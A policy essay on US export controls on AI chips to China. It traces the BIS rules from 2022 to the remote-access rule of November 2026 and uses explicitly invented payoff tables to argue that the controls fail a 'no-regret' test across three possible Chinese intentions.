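# Why semiconductor export controls are not a no-regret measure toward China

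## What the United States restricts, and how the rules have changed

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) require companies to get a government licence, which officials often refuse, before they send China the most advanced AI chips or the memory and machinery used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, issued the first in October 2022 and has changed them every year since. Supporters value the controls mainly because China should need longer to match the best American models if it has less computing power, or compute.

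Whether the time gained by the export controls is worth their drawbacks depends partly on the Chinese government's intentions, which outsiders cannot see well. It may be racing for the lead in AI whatever the United States does, or it may worry enough about an AI catastrophe to accept limits on both countries. Policy analysts call a measure "no-regret" if a government would be glad to have taken it in either case. Judging whether the controls meet that standard requires knowing what they cover and what officials hoped to achieve with them, both of which have changed considerably in four years.

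### The hardware

Developers train an AI model by running a vast amount of simple arithmetic over text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Each use of the finished model requires more of the same arithmetic. AI chips do many of these calculations in parallel, and developers link tens of thousands of them, or more, to train the largest models. A government may be able to count these chips, because they are physical goods that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need a data centre with a large power supply. Algorithms are harder to control because an engineer can email them across a border.

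Very few companies can make this hardware. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the world's AI chips, and its main American competitor is AMD. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for both. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds data to each processor from a stack of memory chips beside it. Without HBM, the processor would spend much of its time idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

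The factories depend in turn on a small group of toolmakers. Lithography machines use light to project a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Other machines deposit thin layers of material on the wafer, etch them away and check the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make many of these.

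The field stays small because a newcomer would have to spend billions of dollars and many years before its first sale, and its few potential customers already trust another supplier. This appeals to a government with influence over these firms because a buyer they refuse has nowhere else to go, at least until it builds a supplier of its own. Computing power is about as concentrated as the firms that supply it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that two countries, in practice the United States and China, account for about 90% of the compute that developers use for the most advanced AI systems.

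### How a licence rule works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, with technical thresholds for each. An exporter has to check the item against the list, then look at the destination, the customer and the intended use. If the combination calls for a licence, the exporter has to apply to BIS, and shipping without one is an offence. The rules also set out how officials should review applications. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), officials currently presume denial for most advanced chips bound for China, which comes close to a ban. They judge certain less powerful ones case by case and presume approval for a range of other countries.

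China is one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules mostly treat all 22 alike. The rules also depend on where a customer is headquartered, not just on its address, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

Much of the hardware never enters the United States, but US law still covers a good part of it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, US jurisdiction extends to foreign-made goods with more than a set share of US content, generally 25%, and to some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology, software or production equipment. The second test matters most for chips because the factories that make advanced ones rely on American tools and design software.

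Four things now need a licence when the customer is Chinese:

- advanced AI chips, and the servers that contain them;
- high-bandwidth memory;
- the equipment for making advanced chips;
- since November 2026, remote access on a large scale, which means renting the use of chips in another country's data centre instead of importing them.

BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by a measure it calls total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. The later H200 has more and faster memory but the same TPP.

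The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12 million "aggregate TPP", the total for all the chips in question. At 16,000 TPP per chip, that is 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure, citing the news site TechCrunch. The comparison of the H100 with the H200 also shows a weakness of TPP. It ignores memory, which has a large effect on how well a chip runs a trained model.

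### Tightening, from 2022 to January 2025

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Earlier policy had aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks later BIS issued its first rule, which restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment together. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) calls it a sea change in US export policy. The rule also limited what American citizens and companies could do to help Chinese chipmakers, even when no American goods were involved.

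The 2022 threshold covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, lowered the performance thresholds, and extended licensing to more countries after it saw Chinese firms obtaining chips through them. BIS (2023) said the purpose was to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its military. Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought the primary concern was to preserve American leadership in AI, with ChatGPT less than a year old. Officials' statements at the time support both readings, but the two lead to different policies. A military aim would justify a narrow control on military users if anyone could enforce one, whereas preserving leadership in AI calls for keeping compute from Chinese firms in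 general.

The December 2024 rules added a third aim, which was to hold back China's own chip industry as well as its access to foreign technology. BIS placed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under control, tightened the equipment rules and added more than 140 names to its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, read the inclusion of HBM as a way to close off workarounds. According to the official press release, the measures should limit China's ability to "indigenize the production of advanced technologies", which here means replacing foreign chips, memory and equipment with Chinese ones.

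In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which went well beyond China. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips, and put a new control on the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised the official aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and large clusters of chips. Chip companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

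Controls on AI models continued. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Commerce Department order of June 2026 that required the AI company Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order applied to every foreign country and was based on concerns about cyberattacks, so it differs from the hardware controls on China.

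### Loosening, from 2025 to January 2026

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 kept it under the thresholds, while its fast memory made it good at running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, citing the risk that it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July the administration had changed its mind and promised licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales.

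Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the July decision was a way to keep Chinese developers hooked on American technology. This is nearly the opposite of the December 2024 argument about chip sales, though both stem from worry about Chinese self-sufficiency. The two arguments are compatible if a government sells China chips but not the machines to make them, and American policy was moving roughly in that direction.

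The next step was a good deal larger. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By TPP the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. President Trump presented the decision as good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and the government was to take 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law in January, moving these chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register attaches conditions:

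- shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that American customers receive;
- production for China may not take factory capacity away from American buyers;
- the Chinese recipient must screen its own users, so that prohibited parties cannot reach the chips remotely.

Licensing records show that Commerce had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, but none had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

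### The rule of November 2026

Many Chinese companies rented computing power abroad while Washington debated what they could buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips, at levels far above what their economies would suggest, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention data centres elsewhere that served such an entity.

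In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. In mid-November BIS released an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect before public comment. The rule has been in force since 19 November, and BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027.

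According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's central provision requires a licence from anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips knowing that they will serve a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or the other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under it by spreading one customer's work over several sites. The requirement continues after export, so a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers on that scale two years later needs a licence then. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own falls outside this provision but remains subject to the earlier controls.

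Several further terms determine how far the provision reaches:

- A customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company counts as a route to that company.
- An exporter who cannot get enough information from a data centre about its customers must assume the worst, because the rule then presumes knowledge of a violation.
- Data centres that already provide "significant" compute to Chinese firms have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
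- Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports it. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling chips to China. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule makes it harder for chip factories to accept an advanced design from a little-known company on the assurance that the chip is not for AI data centres. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

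WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence under its exception for small orders. The firm also doubts that BIS has the legal power to do all of this. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the seller ships nothing to the user. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services but which Congress has not passed.

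BIS now argues that part of the prohibition was already in force. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says in the rule's preamble that "for an entity" always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese firm, including when the firm remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS advises companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. The dispute may well go to court. If BIS lost, Congress would have to pass a law to keep the remote-access control in its present form.

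The official reasons for the November rule combine several older ones. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and also spoke of promoting the adoption of American technology around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a blunter passage from the rule, about preventing companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced" models.

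The press release also acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. On the day of the rule's release, Trump said of less advanced chips, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The January policy on H200-class chips remains in place.

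A government official looking back in 2030 could judge the controls by China's military strength, the American lead in AI, the state of China's chip industry or Nvidia's sales, and could regret them by one measure but not by another. The American lead matters most for the risk of an AI catastrophe, but officials have pursued it less steadily than their other aims.

### What Congress may add

Congress could soon make the controls harder to loosen. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were moving three export-control bills into the annual defence bill, over Chinese protests. The Nvidia affair has since strengthened the effort, and Nvidia has signalled that it might accept some limits. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the main bills. The AI Overwatch Act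 would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China. The Remote Access Security Act would provide the authority that WilmerHale finds missing.

Lau and colleagues report that a revised version of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto.

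As of 3 December 2026, none of these bills had become law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass. One reason for caution is that a bill to give American chip buyers priority dropped out of the 2025 defence bill after Huang met Trump, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. However, Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and Republican leaders may prefer to write the terms before then.

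## What a no-regret measure is, and how to test one against China's intentions

If Congress writes the export controls into law, a later administration will find them hard to undo. It might want to undo them if China's government turned out to worry more about an AI catastrophe than Washington had assumed. A no-regret measure is one the administration would not want to undo even then. The term comes from climate economics, where researchers define it more precisely than politicians usually do.

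### Where the term comes from

Governments have argued since the 1990s about how much to spend on cutting greenhouse gases while scientists were unsure how much damage warming would do. Some cuts looked worth making regardless. For example, insulating a draughty building lowers both its emissions and its heating bill. If the savings exceed the cost of the work, the owner gains even if warming turns out to be harmless.

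The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, based its definition on cases like this. *No Regrets Options*, part of the IPCC's third assessment report, defines no-regret options as emission cuts with negative net costs, because their direct and indirect benefits are large enough to offset their costs. By convention, analysts leave the avoided climate damage out of the benefits.

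The convention of setting the climate benefit at zero makes the definition useful because the analyst only has to check one case. Avoided climate damage is very unlikely to be less than zero for the world as a whole, so a measure that pays for itself with no climate benefit will also pay for itself under any worse climate forecast.

The benefits have to come from elsewhere, and the IPCC (2007) listed the usual sources. Some measures correct a market failure, such as owners not knowing how much heat their buildings lose. Some have side benefits, such as cleaner city air. Carbon taxes also raise money that a government can use to cut more harmful taxes. The IPCC also warned that studies had usually left out some of the external costs and the costs of implementation, so a measure can look free of regret only because a cost was omitted. It is easy to make the same mistake with chip controls by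 counting Nvidia's lost sales, which appear in its accounts, and leaving out the loss of a safety agreement that never happens.

With export controls, the unknown is a government's intentions and not the climate. A no-regret measure toward China is one that leaves the United States at least as well off as not taking it, whichever intentions China has. To put this in symbols, let v(a, s) be the result for the United States of action a when China's government is of type s. A measure m passes if

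v(m, s) ≥ v(no measure, s) for every type s.

Regret is how much worse the chosen option is than the best option, given what turns out to be true. If the government can only take a measure or leave it, a no-regret measure is one with zero regret whatever Beijing intends. When there are more options, a no-regret measure can still leave some regret. Broad controls, for example, could be better than no controls whatever Beijing intends and still leave regret if narrower controls would have done better.

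An analyst has to check export controls against every type of government China might have, because the controls could do actual harm if it is the wrong type. The climate shortcut of checking a single case therefore doesn't work here.

The IPCC also mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regret policy must not rule out better outcomes later, for example through lock-in. Climate researchers had not taken it up at the time, but it matters a good deal for chips, because China would be unlikely to close its new chip factories if Washington lifted the controls. The test therefore has to include lasting effects, not just those of the first few years.

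### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

A measure can fail the no-regret test and still be sensible. House insurance leaves the owner worse off in every year without a fire. People buy it anyway because an uninsured fire would hurt so much that the purchase has a positive expected value, which is the sum of the results in each case weighted by their probabilities. (For insurance, the results have to reflect how much the loss would hurt, not just the money.)

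A no-regret measure has an expected value of zero or more whatever probabilities someone assigns to the cases. Any measure with that property is also no-regret, because one possible assignment puts all the probability on the worst case. So officials who disagree about Beijing's intentions can still agree on a no-regret measure. If a measure has a positive expected value only on some views of those intentions, they have to argue about the probabilities first.

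In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a way of choosing without probabilities, now called minimax regret. An action's regret in a given case is how far it falls short of the best choice in that case, and the rule picks the action whose worst regret is smallest. A standard example has an investor choosing between stocks, bonds and a money-market fund without knowing whether interest rates will rise, stay level or fall. Bonds fall short of the best choice by 5, 1 and 4 points in the three cases. The worst regret is 7 for stocks and 11 for the fund, so an investor following Savage's rule buys bonds, although they are not the best choice in any case. Minimax regret always produces an answer, even when there is no no-regret option.

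Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, is looser still. Analysts model a plan under a wide range of plausible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives in most of those futures but may do badly in a few. It usually includes signs to watch for and a planned response to each. Chip controls that failed the no-regret test on their own could still be part of a robust policy if the government had decided in advance what would lead it to lift them.

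Finally, *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that governments should keep their options open by avoiding heavy regulation of AI for now and building the ability to regulate it well later, through reporting requirements, testing capacity and flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be negligible and most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. Many such steps may also be no-regret measures. But this approach is hard to apply to chip sales, because both selling and restricting have effects that Washington can't reverse. It can't recall chips that Nvidia has already delivered, and lifting controls would not undo what Chinese engineers learned while replacing American equipment.

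### Three possible Beijings

China's leaders may want many things from AI. For the test it is enough to separate three attitudes, because the controls would pay off differently under each:

- A racing Beijing seeks the lead in AI whatever the United States does.
- A conditional Beijing would restrain frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, if it believed the United States would too.
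- A sincere Beijing already gives catastrophic AI risk real weight and would accept costs to reduce it.

There is evidence that Beijing is not simply racing. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two governments agreed that month to hold regular talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, and said the two sides would set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xi repeated his point about human control in Shenzhen in November, according to Chinese state media (Rediff,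 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent said that Xi and Trump also agreed there that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At home, the Chinese government has backed the China AI Safety and Development Association, roughly its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a significant victory for Chinese policy specialists who had long warned of catastrophic risks, though it thought the government's main motive was probably a seat in international discussions. But none of these steps has required Beijing to give up much. A government that was racing could take all of them, especially if it was behind, because an agreed slowdown would hold back the leader more.

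There is also plenty of evidence on the other side. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials often have the security of the Party in mind. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, examined standards that China's internet regulator released in 2025. They require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" top the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards. The group also stresses that the Party treats AI as a source of national strength, and the Carnegie Endowment likewise found that the leadership's immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes Xi's offers of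 open-source AI to developing countries, which would also extend Chinese influence. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy, although the government already had the means to require one. This evidence counts more against a sincere Beijing than against a conditional one. A conditional Beijing would have no reason to hold back until the United States does, and Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation." Until Washington makes a credible offer of restraint, a racing Beijing and a conditional Beijing will look much the same from outside.

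The three types are simplifications. Officials at the internet regulator, the science ministry and the army probably differ among themselves, and an accident, a change of leadership or American policy may change which group has the most influence. Still, anyone who supports or opposes the controls is implicitly assuming some mixture of the three types, and it helps to state that assumption.

### The test, with invented numbers

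The controls have one main benefit for AI safety and two main costs. They give the United States a longer lead, which is the time gained. They also push China toward self-sufficiency in chips (indigenization), which shortens the lead later and reduces American influence over the supply chain. And they may cost some safety cooperation, such as talks, incident channels or verified limits on AI development. The controls pass the test if, for each type of Beijing,

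time gained − spur to indigenization − cooperation lost ≥ 0.

Every number in the table is invented. Researchers disagree widely about how much time the controls gain, and there is little evidence on lost cooperation. I assume that the controls lengthen the American lead by six months, and one point is the value of one of those months if Beijing is racing.

| | Racing Beijing | Conditional Beijing | Sincere Beijing |
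|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Spur to indigenization | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperation lost | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Result with the controls** | **+4** | **−2** | **−6** |
| Result without the controls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret from imposing the controls | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Regret from not imposing them | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the first row fall from left to right because the same six months are worth less if the rival would have been careful anyway. The loss from missed cooperation rises from left to right. The United States loses nothing by annoying Beijing if Beijing is racing, because it would not have kept to a safety agreement. There is more to lose if Beijing is sincere, since it would then have offered the most cooperation.

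The spur is 2 in each column because Chinese chipmakers get new customers and state money whatever Xi thinks about runaway AI. It should arguably be smaller if Beijing is careful, since a Chinese catch-up would then matter less. Lowering it to 1 for a conditional Beijing and 0 for a sincere one gives results of −1 and −4, so the controls still fail the no-regret test.

Now suppose that an official thinks Beijing is racing with probability 0.5, conditional with probability 0.3 and sincere with probability 0.2. The expected value of the controls is

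0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−6) = 2 − 0.6 − 1.2 = +0.2.

So the controls look worth having by a small margin, but they fail the no-regret test in two of the three columns. If the official lowers the probability that Beijing is racing from 50% to 47%, and keeps the other two types in the same proportion to each other, the expected value falls just below zero. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can estimate that probability to within three percentage points.

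An official who followed Savage's minimax regret rule would not impose the controls. The controls have a worst regret of 6, if Beijing turns out to be sincere, whereas doing nothing has a worst regret of 4, if Beijing turns out to be racing. However, the rule's result depends on which other options are being considered. Suppose someone also proposes a total technology embargo, worth +10 against a racing Beijing, −8 against a conditional one and −20 against a sincere one. Its worst regret is 20, so the official would not choose it. But the best possible result against a racing Beijing is now 10, which raises the worst regret of doing nothing to 10, while that of the controls stays at 6. The official would now impose the controls, only because an option he rejects was added. The no-regret test does not have this problem, because it compares each measure only with not taking it.

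A supporter of the controls can reasonably dispute the table. She might think China was going to build its own chip industry anyway, so the controls add a spur of only 1. She might also think Beijing talks about AI safety when it suits Beijing, whatever Washington does about chips, so the cooperation lost is 0. The results are then +5 against a racing Beijing, +2 against a conditional one and 0 against a sincere one, and the controls narrowly pass.

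She needs both changes. If she shows that the controls don't reduce cooperation but leaves the spur at 2, the results are +4, +1 and −1, so the controls still fail against a sincere Beijing. If she halves the spur but leaves the cooperation column unchanged, they fail by more. An opponent would need to change only the spur. If it were 7, the controls would fail even against a racing Beijing, and China's intentions would hardly matter.

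The supporter can also point to a side benefit, as in climate policy. BIS has always said that the controls are partly meant to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. A government that was sincere about AI catastrophe might still threaten Taiwan, so this benefit could be about the same size in every column. If it were worth 6 points, the results would be +10, +4 and 0, and the controls would pass with the other rows unchanged. I think this argument is serious in principle, but it depends on the controls actually weakening China's armed forces.

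An army may need far fewer chips than a company that trains frontier models, so it may more easily get by on domestic or smuggled ones.

### A measure that plausibly passes

Protecting the weights of advanced American models against theft is probably closer to a no-regret measure than the controls are. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of an enormous training run without needing the chips. Winter and Bullock recommend comprehensive voluntary standards for physical security and cybersecurity along the whole supply chain of frontier AI. Against a racing Beijing, better security directly protects the American lead. A conditional Beijing loses nothing it could have bargained for openly, and both governments would find limits on AI easier to keep if neither could evade them by stealing the other's models. A sincere Beijing might even welcome the measure, because the thieves could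 be terrorists, who, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out, could use advanced AI against both countries. Better security also does little to spur indigenization, since no Chinese company loses a supplier. The main drawbacks are the expense and some inconvenience for American researchers, and if these stay modest, the result is probably zero or better in all three columns.

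### Whether the test is too strict to be useful

Someone might object that no real measure passes this test, so failing it doesn't set the controls apart from other measures. With enough imagination, an analyst can come up with Chinese intentions that would make almost any measure backfire. For example, very tight security at American AI companies might convince a suspicious Beijing that the companies were secretly close to a decisive weapon.

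The test only works with a fixed list of cases that people take seriously. The list has three types of Beijing, and anyone who wants to add a fourth should explain why it is likely enough to matter. The suspicious Beijing may deserve a place on it. If so, the security standards would pass the test only with some reassurance, such as publishing the standards.

Climate economists had a similar dispute. According to the IPCC, studies of particular technologies found many emission cuts with negative costs, while models of the whole economy found none. The economy-wide models assumed that the economy was already efficient, so any cut in emissions had to cost something. Likewise, if the United States had already taken every step that is worthwhile whatever Beijing intends, no new measure toward China could pass the no-regret test. It is hard to believe that the United States has done this for the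 security of AI companies. A company whose model is stolen bears only part of the damage, and the country bears the rest, so the company has reason to spend too little on protection. The IPCC gives this kind of market failure as a reason why no-regret options exist and why people fail to take them.

The test would still be useful if very few measures passed, because the columns show where a measure fails. With the invented numbers, the controls fail against both a conditional and a sincere Beijing, and lost cooperation is the largest harm in both columns. Someone who wanted to keep the controls would therefore do well to look for ways to reduce that loss, or for evidence that it is smaller than critics think. Arguing that Beijing is probably racing would raise the expected value of the controls but would not help them pass the test.

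A government can also accept a "low-regret" measure, one that does only slight harm in its worst case. If it tolerated a loss of one point, the controls would pass under the supporter's numbers even with the spur left at 2, where the worst result is −1. They would still fail under the original numbers, where the worst result is −6. In that case the government would have to defend the controls as a bet that Beijing is racing, and say how confident it was.

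## How far the controls slow Chinese AI development

The worked example used an invented figure of six months for how much the controls extend the American lead. Supporters usually say only that the controls buy time. This depends on three things. More compute has to produce better models, the controls have to leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have, and the shortage has to delay Chinese models. There is good evidence that compute matters. It is much harder to say how much of China's shortage comes from the controls rather than a lack of money, or how many months of delay the shortage causes.

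### What more compute is worth

A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data and run more experiments beforehand to find better training methods. Returns diminish, because each doubling of compute brings a roughly similar improvement. A developer with sixteen times its rival's compute is four doublings ahead, which is an advantage, but much less than a sixteenfold one.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about 6.5 months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), a summary of its analysis for a trading news site. American developers have about 16 times as much training compute, which would imply a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers did not also learn from the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation.

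Thirteen months over four doublings is a little more than three months of lead per doubling, or about half that after accounting for distillation. This conversion rate is crude because it treats every doubling as equally valuable, and it comes from a group with a position on the question. But most estimates of the controls' effect are in chips, so some such rate is needed to convert them to months.

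### How much compute China has

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit equal to the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers. The newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the H20 as about 0.15. Like the measure BIS uses, the unit ignores memory, so it understates the value of the H20, which is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

The most detailed public count of China's compute is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2026. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies get through every route.

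| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total was about 14% of the world's stock, which ChinaTalk assumed to be 20 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and got nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk claimed only that its estimate was accurate to within an order of magnitude.

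A Chinese government figure provides a rough check on the table. China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the table's 1.8 million without remote access, but it equals only half as many if they were counting 8-bit operations.

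The totals have grown since. In October 2026 IFP put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report. IFP expected American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the 2027 figure. Worldwide, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Customs and production records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

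That ratio is about seven to one, well below IFP's sixteen to one for training compute. Part of the difference may come from how China distributes its chips. Training a frontier model takes one very large cluster, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also criticises Chinese industrial policy for allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently, a problem that American rules didn't cause.

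### Chinese chips and legal imports

Chips made in China are the largest category that Chinese companies own, but they are hard to use for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. However, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether this is technically plausible. The AI company DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Whether Chinese factories can make enough such chips depends largely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

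Chinese companies legally bought roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls. They bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s during the year when the rules still allowed chips with slower connections. According to ChinaTalk's figures, their legal purchases before the October 2023 rule came to about 218,000 H100e, nearly half of all legal imports. Most of the rest was 1.5 million H20s.

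The next burst of chip sales should have come from the H200, which the administration moved to case-by-case licensing in January 2026. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, published the licensing records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). About 30% of the approved chips were for three of China's main AI developers: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

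An approval only permits a sale, and few sales seem to have followed. The released records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in November that it had made "limited shipments" and then stopped. Commerce has not published the number delivered, but adding all 880,000 approved chips to China's stock would mostly count chips that never arrived.

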